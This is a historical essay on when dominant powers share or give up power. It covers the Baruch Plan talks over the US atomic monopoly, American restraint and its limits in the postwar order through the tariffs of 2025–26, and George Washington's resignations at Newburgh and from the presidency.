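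Inspectors might also have given the American air force the accurate list of Soviet mines and laboratories that it lacked and would have needed to destroy the atomic programme. Even if the United States had no plan to attack, foreigners travelling freely through the Soviet Union would have seen how badly the war had damaged it. Stalin's government treated Western ignorance of that weakness as one of its main protections.

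Under the plan that the majority on the UN commission supported, the commission would decide when to move from one stage to the next. The Soviet Union had one reliable ally there. If the majority kept finding that a stage was incomplete, the United States could keep its bombs for years without breaking the treaty. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

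Even if the plan had succeeded completely, it would have left the two countries unequal. American engineers would still have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet engineers would have had to stop before building one. If the treaty had collapsed ten years later, the Americans could have rearmed much faster. The Soviets therefore had good reason to see the plan as a monopoly that would last as long as the Americans wanted, followed by a permanent American head start.

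American officials ran risks too. They did not want the Soviets to learn how few bombs they had, or that they were secretly trying to buy up the world's best uranium. Technical details were also valuable to the Soviets, because Stalin had ordered his scientists to copy the American process. The US government had already helped them by publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, in August 1945. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and 30,000 copies printed.

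But the Soviet Union would have faced its risks near the beginning of the sequence, before the United States faced its greatest one at the end. Neither government could have removed its own early risk without increasing the other's.

### How sincere the offer was

Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that Oppenheimer, Lilienthal and the other consultants thought their plan could work and was the most realistic way to deal with the bomb. Stimson had also come to believe in an agreement, although he had earlier wanted to make the Soviets liberalise their political system in return for one. His retirement may have made it easier for him to support one. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he saw international control as a possible legacy that involved little personal risk, and that officials about to leave office may be good people to approach with idealistic proposals.

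Others supported negotiations but did not want them to change much. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress. Some officials expected the talks to fail and wanted the public to blame the Soviets for the failure. Baruch and his team thought their first proposal was the most the country could safely offer. They were content with no agreement because they expected the United States to dominate in atomic weapons for decades. One historian even suggests that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda.

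Truman's position is harder to determine. He was interested enough to have a plan prepared and presented, but in July 1946 he wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. The letter is compatible with the public offer, which also put disarmament last. But by then he was losing interest. Soviet pressure on Turkey and Iran, and the exposure of a spy ring in Canada, had convinced him and many others that concessions would achieve nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that from the middle of 1946 the administration negotiated only for propaganda, which would mean it gave up hope at about the time Baruch made his speech.

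Oppenheimer later described the Baruch Plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). He blamed the Soviets for much of the failure but also criticised his own government for never taking the matter directly to the top Soviet leaders and for preaching openness while guarding its secrets. By mid-1947 even he was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

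The United States limited its cooperation even with Britain, an ally that had helped to build the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to cooperate during the war and afterwards. In April 1946, when the British asked for help in building production plants, Truman replied that the agreement covered only basic science. The Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which he signed that August, barred the government from sharing even industrial information with any foreign country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Britain restarted its own programme and tested a bomb in 1952.

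The Act doesn't prove that the offer to the United Nations was insincere. Congress included a clause letting an international control treaty override the Act wherever the two conflicted. The government also had a reason for turning the British down that had little to do with hoarding. Wu says American officials thought a private partnership could not stay secret under the UN Charter, and public talks on control were about to start. Still, the government would not share reactor designs with its closest partner, so it was unlikely to take many risks for an agreement with Stalin.

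American factories also kept making bombs throughout the talks, as Acheson's letter had said they could. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked in 1946 why the plan allowed this for most of the transition. The Americans could reasonably answer that the Soviet programme had not stopped either. Continued production shows that the Americans were guarding against the talks failing, which a sincere negotiator might also do.

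On this evidence, a few influential Americans were willing to give up the monopoly, and for several months they shaped official policy. The government as a whole was willing to give it up only if it could first be certain that no other country could build a bomb, and it never had to show whether it would keep its word.

### Whether the talks could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that several causes were each strong enough to make an agreement unlikely. One was the staging problem. Another was inspection, because any system thorough enough to reassure the American government would have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its survival. Many American officials also wanted the bomb as a defence against the Soviet army and did not fear an arms race they expected to win.

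After August 1945, Stalin committed himself to building a bomb. He thought he could catch up, seemed to have little fear of atomic war, and refused to let foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Documents in the UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely, though they did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

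The Americans handled the offer badly, and secrecy was especially damaging. Groves could win arguments about how long the monopoly would last because he had information that his opponents lacked or could not discuss. The debate over a domestic atomic law took up much of the time that scientists might have spent on the international plan. Even so, Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the talks would have succeeded with better policymaking. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet government willing to accept junior status, two sides of roughly equal strength, or leaders far more worried about the arms race.

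They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome. One historian has speculated, for instance, that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore recommend learning from how people reasoned and behaved rather than from the result. This is good advice for studying when powerful actors share. The arguments inside the American government are better evidence of American generosity than the collapse of the talks, because Stalin would probably have rejected even a much better offer.

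### Why the United States did not use its monopoly

Instead of sharing its atomic bombs, the United States could have used its monopoly to threaten the Soviet Union until it stopped its own programme, or it could have attacked. Several prominent people wanted it to do one or the other.

The generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured force to keep the Soviets from getting the bomb. The political scientist James Burnham proposed in 1947 that the United States try to subvert the Soviet government and, if that failed, bomb its military. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed making Moscow choose between accepting the Baruch Plan and having its atomic plants destroyed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell called for a threat of war as part of a plan for world peace. One listener remembered him arguing that the United States should attack before the Soviets had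 a bomb, because a later war between two atomic powers would be far worse.

Russell and Bohr both thought that the American monopoly would be short and that an arms race would be catastrophic. Bohr concluded that the United States should use its lead to strike a bargain, while Russell concluded that it should use its lead to prevent a rival from arising. Expecting to lose an advantage can therefore make a powerful state more willing to share or more willing to attack.

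The United States could not have done much with the bombs it had. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number at about seven at the end of 1946, 13 at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949. In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 98 bombs and another 98 in reserve. Secrecy was so strict that they did not know how far short the arsenal fell, and none of the bases they meant to use could store or load an atomic bomb. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few bombs there were. The Soviet atomic plants were scattered, and planners lacked reliable information about where they were.

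Soviet ground forces made the problem worse. The Red Army shrank from about 500 divisions at the end of the war to 175, but the remaining divisions had more firepower and could move faster. The Western powers faced them with roughly 775,000 soldiers in Germany, Austria and the rest of western Europe outside Britain. The American army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, because voters and soldiers wanted the troops home. Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike on Soviet atomic plants would probably have led to general war, with the Soviets occupying much of Europe for at least a year. Their crude estimates are millions of Soviet dead and hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of dead among America's allies.

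These obstacles help explain why the United States did not attack, but it could still have tried threats. Its leaders did hope, to some extent, that the bomb would win concessions without anyone having to mention it. Byrnes found in late 1945 that it didn't, and Stalin seems to have believed that his large army would make up for the lack of a bomb. To threaten more openly, Truman would have needed to be ready to fight a war he could not be confident of winning quickly.

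Moral objections also mattered, though it is hard to say how much. Some policymakers thought that starting a war would violate American principles, and Acheson and others expressed concern when officials discussed the idea more openly in 1950 and 1951. Public opinion was only a partial barrier. People were tired of war and wanted the troops home, and preventive war was unpopular, but in a 1947 poll a majority said they would be willing for the United States to start an atomic war. Support for preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the American monopoly had already ended.

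Officials also saw less need for force than Russell did. Many assumed that the American lead would last for years, and some were so sure of it that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. They worried more about Soviet expansion than about a Soviet bomb, and thought they could contain it through diplomacy, alliances and the Marshall Plan. If they had known how quickly Soviet scientists were progressing, they might have taken the case for an attack more seriously. American restraint in these years is therefore weak evidence of generosity, since it was largely due to a small arsenal, a large Soviet army and the mistaken belief that the lead would last.

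### Which conditions were present

Expected decline was the most important of the seven conditions. In October 1945 Truman publicly endorsed the view that no nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons for long, and the Acheson-Lilienthal plan rested on that belief. But officials disagreed about how soon the monopoly would end, and their forecasts tended to match the policies they favored. Bush and Conant, who expected a rival within about four years, were among the first to propose international control. Groves, who usually predicted that a rival would take twenty years, wanted American supremacy unless a watertight agreement could outlaw the weapons. Truman accepted Groves's view in early 1946, and his interest in an agreement faded soon afterwards.

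This pattern fits the theory that holders share when they expect to lose their advantage anyway, though the policies may have partly shaped the forecasts. Groves also had his own reasons for optimism, since he was trying to corner the world's uranium. But expecting to lose an advantage is not enough to make people willing to share it. In surveys from September 1945, about 90% of Americans thought other countries would soon have the bomb, yet about 70% did not want to share the secret.

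The United States faced little threat in 1946, because nobody could take the bomb from it by force. Its leaders feared a future atomic war more than any immediate loss. The country had a limited need for cooperation, because it could not rid the world of atomic weapons unless the Soviet Union consented to inspections, but it could keep its own without that consent.

The United States had neither a way to bind both sides to an agreement nor a safe way to give up the bomb. Negotiators spent three years trying to design institutions that neither side could gain by abandoning, but failed. American officials also had no assurance that western Europe would be safe from the Soviet army once the bombs were gone.

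The scientists and some officials acted from conviction, but concern for reputation was more widespread. Stimson cared about his legacy, and Baruch wanted the Soviets to take the blame. The United States would have given up its own bombs and plants, so the loss would not have fallen on a third party. In the early stages, however, the Americans were asking the Soviet Union to take most of the risk.

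## American restraint in building the postwar order

While the atomic talks were failing, the United States was giving other countries money, access to its market and promises of military protection. It had a great deal to give, since by common estimates it made about half of the world's manufactured goods in 1945 and held about two-thirds of the gold in government reserves. Around 12 million Americans were in the armed forces. The Soviet Union had forces of similar size, but it had lost more than 20 million people and much of its industry, while the American economy had grown greatly during the war.

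Ikenberry's theory is that victors accept limits on their power to make their gains last. He thinks the United States came out of the Second World War further ahead of other states than any earlier victor in such an important war, and then tried to build more international institutions than any great power had before. These institutions gave weaker countries some say in how the United States used its power, though it kept much of that power outside their influence.

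### What the United States shared and what it kept

| What it shared | What it kept |
|---|---|
| Loan to Britain, 1946: $3.75 billion at 2% interest, repayable over 50 years | Conditions on British monetary policy |
| Marshall Plan, 1948 to 1952: about $13 billion for western Europe, mostly as grants | Influence over how Europe rebuilt its economies |
| Access to the American market | Freedom to raise tariffs again if it would bear the consequences |
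| Votes for other members in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank | About a third of the votes in each at the start |
| One vote for every country in the UN General Assembly | A permanent seat and a veto in the Security Council |
| A promise, from 1949, to help defend its NATO allies | Bases in Europe, command of NATO's forces and the choice of how to respond |
| A promise to exchange other governments' dollars for gold | The dollar's position as the world's main reserve currency |

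The Marshall Plan cost about 5% of one year's American national income, spread over four years. Washington insisted that the European governments divide the money among themselves. Ikenberry's *Liberal Leviathan* describes the joint organisation they set up to do this, which also questioned each government closely about its economic policy. Before the war, governments would have regarded such questions as foreign interference. American officials wanted governments to accept them because they blamed nationalism for much of Europe's trouble. During the NATO negotiations in 1948, one American official said his country would not "rebuild a fire-trap".

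The United States also let its allies discriminate against its exports. It encouraged a European customs union that would put a common tariff on American goods, and it accepted high Japanese trade barriers and limits on American investment in Japan. American firms lost business as a result, but the government expected richer allies to be more stable and loyal.

Votes in the IMF and World Bank depended mainly on how much money each member put in. The American share of IMF votes has since fallen to about a sixth. But members raised the majority needed for the Fund's most important decisions from 80% to 85%, so the United States can still block them alone.

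The 1946 loan was a harder bargain. To get it, Britain had to join the IMF and World Bank and, within a year, let foreigners change pounds into dollars. It began doing so in July 1947, but so many people wanted dollars that the government ended this after five weeks. Trachtenberg (2025), in *The Rules-Based International Order*, a critical history of the postwar arrangements, recounts how angry the economist John Maynard Keynes had become by early 1946. Keynes was one of the two main designers of both institutions, which the Bretton Woods conference set up in 1944. He had at first hoped they would carry Britain through its postwar dollar shortage, but by late 1943 it was clear they would not. In March 1946 he wrote an article urging Britain not to join, and colleagues had to talk him out of publishing it.

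The NATO guarantee also left the United States considerable freedom to act as it chose. The treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but each member need only take "such action as it deems necessary". An American officer has always commanded the alliance's forces in Europe. Trachtenberg notes that the United States also created a separate American command in Europe so that it could fight without its allies' agreement.

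### Why weaker countries might have trusted the offer

In Ikenberry's theory, weaker countries had to believe that the United States would neither dominate nor abandon them. He thinks consultation within the new institutions and the openness of American politics helped to reassure them. An allied government could follow a dispute between the president and Congress in the newspapers, lobby both sides and judge how serious a proposal was. Ikenberry calls these chances to influence American policy "voice opportunities". They somewhat limited the United States' freedom to act, but made its allies more willing to cooperate.

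He tests the argument by comparing 1945 with two earlier peace settlements. Britain was the leading power in 1815, after the defeat of Napoleon, and also tried to use institutions to restrain the great powers. A proposal for a general security guarantee failed, mainly because the governments could not make commitments that others trusted. Russia's foreign policy, for instance, depended on the personal and rather eccentric views of Tsar Alexander I.

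By 1919 most of the leading Western powers were democracies, and President Woodrow Wilson had much more ambitious plans than Britain had in 1815. European leaders wanted an American security commitment. Ikenberry thinks a deal was within reach, and blames its failure on Wilson's stubbornness, clumsy use of American power and missed opportunities. In 1945 the United States had a greater lead in power than it had in 1919 or Britain had in 1815. Its main partners were democracies or soon would be, and they badly wanted its help. The resulting settlement was the most institutionalised of the three.

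This pattern fits the theory, but three cases are too few to separate the possible causes. Both the American lead and the danger from a rival were larger in 1945 than in 1919. The United States was already an open democracy in 1919, yet the Senate rejected Wilson's League of Nations and the government later demanded repayment of its allies' war debts. The theory is still defensible if Wilson's personality explains that failure, but it is harder to defend if the failure happened because Americans saw no serious threat in Europe.

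The negotiations after 1945 offer better evidence that Europeans wanted the United States to be bound. France would accept German recovery only within a security arrangement that included the Americans. When a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether NATO reassured western Europe about Germany as well as Russia, he replied that it worked "in all directions". The French wanted the United States to stay at least as much as they feared its power.

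The United States shared much less power in Asia than in Europe, though its own politics were just as open. It made separate treaties with Japan, South Korea and others, so each weak partner faced it alone. In *Power and liberal order*, Ikenberry (2005) sees this arrangement as a hint of how an American empire might work. Openness at home alone therefore cannot explain why the United States accepted more restraint in Europe.

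### How much the Soviet threat explains

The United States may instead have been paying for allies against the Soviet Union, and the timing of its aid supports this explanation. In 1946 it lent money to Britain, its closest wartime partner, at interest and on terms that soon caused a crisis. By 1948, when relations with Moscow had collapsed, it was sending western Europe more than three times as much and asking for little of it back.

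The Soviet threat explains the IMF and World Bank less well. The Soviet Union was still an ally when its delegates joined those of 43 other countries at Bretton Woods in July 1944. Ikenberry argues that American officials had wanted an open, managed order among the Western democracies since at least 1941. They remembered the trade wars of the 1930s and did not think any country could end mass unemployment alone.

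Trachtenberg thinks this makes the politicians sound much more liberal than they were. President Roosevelt wanted four "policemen" to run the postwar world: the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. Every other country, even France, would be permanently disarmed, and the four would blockade or bomb any that threatened the peace. In July 1945, Truman had no objection to Soviet control of the countries the Red Army had occupied, saying, "I don't think it is so bad." In Trachtenberg's account, American leaders were mostly trying to get along with the Soviet Union, and they turned to building a Western alliance when that failed.

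Ikenberry accepts much of this history. He acknowledges that Roosevelt wanted the wartime allies to keep the peace together, and he doubts that NATO would have become so formal without the Cold War. But he thinks the Western countries would still have needed some kind of security partnership and would probably have arranged one. No one can test this. The evidence suggests that American planners wanted economic institutions whatever the Soviets did, but that fear of the Soviets explains most of the money and nearly all of the military commitment.

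The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 tested whether America's alliances depended on a common enemy. Ikenberry (2002), in *America Unrivaled*, reports that the American economy grew by 27% between 1990 and 1998, against 15% for the European Union and 9% for Japan. By the end of the decade the United States was doing about 80% of the world's military research and development. Yet its allies did not leave or join forces against it, and NATO and the alliance with Japan grew closer.

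The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was not persuaded. He expected other countries to balance against the United States eventually, and thought that a state without rivals has nothing to restrain it. The alliances did outlast the Soviet Union, which suggests that they offered members something besides protection from it. But the allies may have stayed because they still gained from American power, even if the institutions did little to limit it.

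### Whether the rules restrained the United States

Critics also point out that the rules favoured the United States, which had done most to write them. Ikenberry agrees, and treats this as part of his explanation. American officials expected to dominate the new institutions and to get results they liked without forcing every decision. A powerful country is more likely to keep rules that suit it, but it is less clear whether it would keep a rule that had become inconvenient.

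In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praises Ikenberry's account of how victors use restraint but doubts that interlocking institutions can really limit the strongest state. Trachtenberg reaches a similar conclusion about NATO. He accepts that it made American protection more dependable, partly because so many countries joined. But during the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962, the United States consulted Britain and France about what to do if the Soviets cut off access to the city, and was prepared to act alone if those allies refused.

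The Europeans sometimes got their way. In late 1950 the United States wanted to rearm West Germany quickly, and threatened to keep its combat troops out of Europe unless the allies agreed. The allies refused, as did many Germans, and Washington had to change course. In 1954 the French parliament killed a plan for a joint European army that President Eisenhower had badly wanted.

Both results came from America's need for its allies and owed little to NATO's rules. The United States needed European soldiers and territory to hold back the Soviet Union, and the alliance could be effective only if its members cooperated. Even West Germany, which was militarily weak and not yet fully independent, could therefore refuse an American demand.

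Charles de Gaulle, the French president from 1959 to 1969, thought NATO helped the United States dominate Europe by disguising that dominance. Trachtenberg disagrees, because everybody could see that Europe depended on American arms. He thinks the American security guarantee gave France more freedom, because de Gaulle could defy Washington on other matters knowing that the Americans would defend western Europe for their own reasons. If he is right, the guarantee protected the allies' independence better than any rule about consultation.

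Ikenberry has retreated somewhat from his original claim. In *Liberal Leviathan* he distinguishes two versions of it. The strong version is that the United States had tied itself to so many institutions that it could not break free. The weaker one is that it could break free but would not want to, and would suffer if it did. He concedes that the George W. Bush administration tried to break free. It rejected treaties on climate and international criminal justice and invaded Iraq despite widespread opposition abroad. Ikenberry thinks Bush may have suffered for this, and notes that the administration moved back towards its allies in its last years.

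The weaker version is more plausible but harder to test, because almost any government that abandons a commitment will suffer some loss that observers can later call its punishment. The theory holds only if the loss is large enough to change a government's mind.

### The end of gold convertibility in 1971

The promise to exchange dollars for gold was a better test of American restraint than most promises, because keeping it became expensive. Under the Bretton Woods system, governments fixed their currencies against the dollar, and the United States sold gold to other governments at $35 an ounce. The system did not fully operate until the end of 1958, when the main European currencies became convertible.

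The arrangement let the United States spend more abroad than it earned. It could pay for imports, foreign investment and overseas troops in dollars, which foreign central banks would often keep as reserves. Other countries first had to earn or borrow foreign currency. French leaders complained of an "exorbitant privilege". The United States put heavy pressure on West Germany, which relied on it for defence, to keep holding dollars instead of exchanging them for gold.

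But the same dollars were claims on the American gold stock, and France in particular was willing to exchange them for gold. The stock fell from a peak of nearly $25 billion in 1949 to about $10 billion in 1971. To slow the losses, American governments restricted investment abroad and asked other countries for financial help. They also worried about the cost of keeping troops overseas. Most countries in this position could devalue, but this was especially difficult for the United States because so many governments had saved in dollars on the understanding that they were as good as gold. Trachtenberg says that American leaders came to regard the system as a straitjacket.

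In August 1971 President Richard Nixon stopped selling gold to foreign governments. He gave the allies no say in the decision. He also put a 10% surcharge on imports to press them into raising the value of their currencies. They agreed that December, and he dropped the surcharge. By 1973 the major currencies were floating against one another.

The American promise to exchange dollars for gold restrained the country's policy for about thirteen years because other governments held dollars they could redeem. Once the United States decided that the restraint was too burdensome, nobody could enforce it. Its partners were not ruined. World trade, measured as exports plus imports, had risen only from 22% to 24% of world output during the 1960s, and it grew much faster after the fixed rates ended. Many economists now think the system had encouraged trade barriers, since governments used them to avoid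 running out of reserves. The American decision was selfish and one-sided, but the commitment it broke may not have been worth keeping.

### Tariffs and withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second administration has pulled back from a much wider range of commitments. On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, which it had helped to found in 1948. Both withdrawals took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered the government to leave 66 other international bodies, nearly half of them connected with the UN.

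In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every country, with rates of 20% for the European Union and 24% for Japan. These were well above the limits the United States had accepted in decades of trade agreements. The World Trade Organization could not give America's trading partners a final ruling, because its appeals body had stopped working in 2019 after the United States blocked new judges. That summer the European Union and Japan each accepted a 15% tariff on most of their goods. They relied on American protection and the American market, and retaliation would have put both at risk.

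An American court did more to restrain the president. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had used for many of his tariffs did not authorise them, though he soon announced new ones under another law. The ruling partly supports Ikenberry's argument that domestic institutions make American power more predictable. But American voters had twice elected a president who rejected the postwar bargain. An open political system lets allies follow the debate, but voters can still repudiate a promise made to them.

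The allies also began to doubt that the United States would protect them. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a security conference in Munich that he worried less about Russia or China than about Europe's retreat from its own values. Friedrich Merz, who soon became Germany's chancellor, spoke of an "epochal rupture" with the United States, according to Trachtenberg.

The administration was more careful with institutions in which the United States has special powers. The 66 bodies on Trump's list did not include the IMF, the World Bank or NATO, and the United States kept its Security Council seat. It lost much less influence by giving up one vote among nearly 200 than it would have by giving up a veto. American commitments seem to have lasted best in institutions whose founding terms gave the United States the most privileges.

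In *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive* (2018), Ikenberry argued that the order would outlast its crisis. He had already distinguished open, rule-based relations between countries from American leadership of them, and such relations may well continue without that leadership. Recent events do not refute his forecast, but they count against the idea that a dominant state becomes unable, or even very reluctant, to take back what it once conceded. It is still unclear whether the United States will suffer enough from its reversals to regret them.

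### Which conditions were present

Glaser (2019) objects that the idea of a liberal order concerns relations among its members and neglects their relations with states outside it. The distinction matters here because the United States treated its allies and rivals very differently, and for different reasons.

The need for cooperation was the strongest of the seven conditions in America's dealings with its allies. The United States wanted bases, soldiers and trading partners, and it could not get them from hostile or bankrupt countries. The same need explains its generosity to West Germany and Japan. In Japan, American officials at first concentrated on democracy and economic reform, including land reform, but turned to reviving industry as the Communists won control of China. Both former enemies recovered as junior partners, with American troops on their soil and limits on their armed forces.

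There was also a threat, though more to western Europe and America's position there than to the United States itself. Expected decline probably mattered less. American officials knew that successful aid would narrow their lead, and Ikenberry sees the institutions as an investment in the country's future security. But Trachtenberg's history suggests that officials mostly dealt with problems as they arose and were not trying to preserve what they could of a declining position.

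The United States had real but incomplete means of binding itself, as events in 1971 and 2025 showed. It had little reason to doubt a safe exit, since it remained the strongest member of almost everything it joined. It funded the Marshall Plan with its own taxpayers' money, though foreign holders of dollars later helped to finance American spending. Conviction also played some part. Truman carried in his wallet a Tennyson poem that imagines a world at peace under a common parliament, but Acheson, who did much of the practical work, was sceptical of the United Nations.

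The United States shared much less with the Soviet Union. It invited the Soviets to join the Marshall Plan in 1947, but on terms that its officials expected them to refuse, and they did. It showed restraint mainly by not challenging them where doing so might have meant war. Trachtenberg thinks this restraint did more to keep the peace than any liberal institution. By his account, the two sides reached an unwritten understanding under President Kennedy in the early 1960s. West Germany would have no nuclear weapons, American troops would stay to defend it, and the Soviets would accept the existing division of Europe, including the Western position in Berlin.

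The threat of war is enough to explain that bargain, and much of the burden fell on others. West Germany gave up nuclear weapons, which Britain and France both had, and eastern Europeans remained under Soviet control for nearly thirty more years.

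## George Washington's two retirements

Washington twice gave up the most powerful position in the United States. He resigned command of the army in December 1783, and in September 1796 he announced that he would not seek a third term as president. His reasons overlapped, but he had much less power to keep in 1783 than in 1796.

### The unpaid army at Newburgh

After the British defeat at Yorktown in October 1781, the American army had little fighting left to do but was still waiting for its wages. Congress could not tax, so it had to ask the thirteen states for money, and they grew more reluctant to send it as the danger receded. A proposed federal duty on imports failed when Rhode Island refused and Virginia withdrew its consent. By early 1783, according to Teaching American History's *The Newburgh Address*, Congress was nearly insolvent, and most officers had gone months without pay, some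 of them years.

In an October 1782 letter, collected in *George Washington* (1988), Washington warned the secretary at war that the army's patience was almost exhausted. Officers had gone into debt to dress as their rank required and could offer a visiting Frenchman only bad whiskey and a bit of beef. Washington thought the men would stay quiet in the field but feared what they might do in winter quarters, so he gave up a winter at home to stay with them.

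Some officers imagined replacing Congress with a king. When Lieutenant Colonel Lewis Nicola suggested this to Washington in 1782, Washington replied that nothing in the war had given him "more painful sensations", as Teaching American History recounts.

On 10 March 1783, anonymous papers circulated in the army camp near Newburgh, New York, calling the officers to a meeting. The writer urged the army to move into unsettled country if the war continued, leaving the nation to defend itself, and, if peace came, to refuse to disband until Congress had met its claims. Washington condemned the meeting and called another for 15 March, where he asked the officers to trust Congress and promised to press their case. They backed him unanimously. Stockwell's *Newburgh Address* credits Washington's many letters to Congress with eventually winning the officers five years' full pay.

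Washington suspected that politicians in Philadelphia had planned the Newburgh affair to frighten Congress and the states into paying their debts. Mount Vernon's *Newburgh Conspiracy* also says that nationalists there, who wanted a stronger central government, tried to stir up the army. It leaves open whether a few extreme officers around General Horatio Gates also planned a coup. In From the Desk's *10 Questions with David Head*, the historian David Head says that scholars in the 1970s disagreed about whether there had been a conspiracy at all.

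### What he could have kept in 1783

Washington could probably have overthrown Congress, which had no money and no other army to protect it. Ruling the country afterwards would have been much harder, because he would have needed taxes from states that would not pay even Congress. The army could have seized food and supplies, as hungry troops had already done once or twice, but Washington told Alexander Hamilton in March 1783 that doing so again would "end in blood".

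The soldiers did not want a long campaign against their own country either. OLLI at UNT's *Newburgh Conspiracy* describes them as anxious to go home. Washington thought the officers would compete to retire if they could leave as well off as they had been when they joined. At Newburgh he called both of the anonymous writer's proposals a "physical impossibility". He had good reason to exaggerate to that audience, but three days later he made much the same point privately to Joseph Jones, a Virginia delegate to Congress. He wrote that the officers could achieve no good by force, though they could do a great deal of harm.

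By December, Washington had even less power to give up. Britain had signed a peace treaty, most of the soldiers had gone home, and he had issued his farewell orders in early November. He made the more important decision in March, when he still commanded an angry army and chose to calm it.

Washington could still have sought a political reward for his victory. Earlier generals such as Oliver Cromwell and the Duke of Marlborough had sought rewards to match their military success, according to an essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review. In his *Resignation Address*, Washington instead took leave of "all the employments of public life". He even resigned from the vestry, the body that ran his local parish.

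His letters from March 1783 are the best evidence that he acted from conviction. He shared the nationalists' main aim and wrote that unless Congress gained more power, the blood and money spent on the war would have achieved nothing. He was willing to use the army's anger as an argument and told Jones that any delegates who opposed justice for the army would be responsible for the horrors that followed. But he would not let the army compel a decision, even for a cause he believed in.

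### A reputation for leaving

Washington and his audience both struggled with their feelings at Annapolis on 23 December. McDonald's *Cincinnatus Reborn* quotes a Maryland congressman who remembered that the "spectators all wept". Congress's formal reply, reproduced in the American Revolution Institute's *United States Congress to George Washington December 23 1783* (2021), praised him for always regarding "the rights of the civil power".

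Many people compared Washington to Cincinnatus, a Roman of the fifth century BC. In the legend, Rome gives Cincinnatus almost unlimited power in an emergency, and he wins quickly and returns to his farm. Historians still argue over how much of this is true, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *Cincinnatus*, but educated Americans knew the story and admired it. Washington also loved Joseph Addison's play *Cato*, about a Roman who defied Julius Caesar, and had it performed for his troops at Valley Forge in 1778.

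Washington cared about personal rewards. Hein (2023) calls him exceedingly ambitious and hungry for fame, wealth, status and control. The *Virginia Quarterly Review* essay argues that he knew exactly what effect his resignation would have and spent the rest of his life protecting the reputation it brought him. When Virginia gave him 150 shares in two canal companies in the winter of 1784–85, he wrote anxiously to friends and politicians to ask how accepting them would look. Thomas Jefferson told him that declining would add to his reputation, and Washington gave the shares to a college.

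Leaving office was attractive in itself to a man who wanted this kind of fame. *Social Change and Collective Memory* (Schwartz, 1991) describes hundreds of funeral eulogies for Washington, mostly by members of the Federalist party, which he favoured. They praised him for being content with fame rather than power, and for winning the war by restraint and persistence instead of brilliant victories. The speakers had political reasons to idealise him, so the eulogies are better evidence of what his admirers valued than of what he thought.

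Admiration of this kind can fade. Schwartz reports that the number of biographical works about Washington fell from 86 in the 1850s to 47 in the 1860s. After the Civil War, critics increasingly saw coldness in the self-control that earlier Americans had admired, and by 1920 magazines were publishing about three times as many articles on Abraham Lincoln as on Washington. Someone who gives up power to impress later generations can't be sure what those generations will admire.

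In his lifetime, however, Washington's reputation brought him more power. He hesitated to attend the Constitutional Convention of 1787 because he had promised to stay out of public life. According to the Virginia Quarterly Review, he went because he feared people would think he wanted the federal government to fail so that he could take over. The delegates then created a strong presidency because they expected him to be the first to hold it. He could hardly have planned this in 1783, but by the time he left the presidency he knew that giving up an office did not have to end his influence.

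### What George III said

The most famous tribute to Washington's restraint is attributed to George III, the king he had defeated, who supposedly said that if Washington went back to private life, he would be "the greatest man in the world". The only source for the remark is Benjamin West, an American-born painter at the British court. The Library of Congress' *George Washington, “The Greatest Man in the World”?* (2022) traces the story to two people who wrote down what West told them.

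Rufus King, the American minister in London, wrote the earlier account in May 1797. In it, George III was speaking about Washington's retirement from the presidency two months before. The king thought that this act, together with what had gone before, made Washington "the greatest character of the age". West added that the king had said nothing to him about Washington's resignation from the army.

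The better-known wording comes from the 28 December 1799 diary entry of Joseph Farington, another painter. In that account, West placed the conversation in the summer of 1782, while Washington still commanded the army. George III asked what Washington would do if America became independent, West guessed that he would retire, and the king made his remark.

Both accounts are second-hand, and Farington wrote his down seventeen years after the supposed event. The Library of Congress suspects that West combined several conversations but sees no real confusion about what the king said. George III quite likely admired Washington, since West told the story at least twice and the king had himself considered abdicating. The exact words and the occasion are much less certain. Rufus King's version is more reliable because he recorded it so soon after Washington left office, so the tribute probably belongs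 to the second retirement, although modern accounts, including McDonald's, often attach it to the first.

There is weaker evidence that George III had Washington on his mind. The Library of Congress (2020) quotes a letter repeating gossip that the king, while ill, had imagined he was Washington at the head of the American army.

### Leaving the presidency

Washington first tried to retire after a single term. In May 1792 he asked James Madison to draft a farewell address that would mention his age and his wish for a private life. He could not decide how to announce his plan. People might think him vain or suspect he wanted them to beg him to stay if he spoke early, but they would assume he was willing to serve again if he said nothing.

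Washington's advisers wanted him to stay in office. In a letter quoted by RallyPoint, Hamilton warned him that retiring would be "critically hazardous to your own reputation". Concern for his reputation could therefore be a reason to keep power as well as to give it up.

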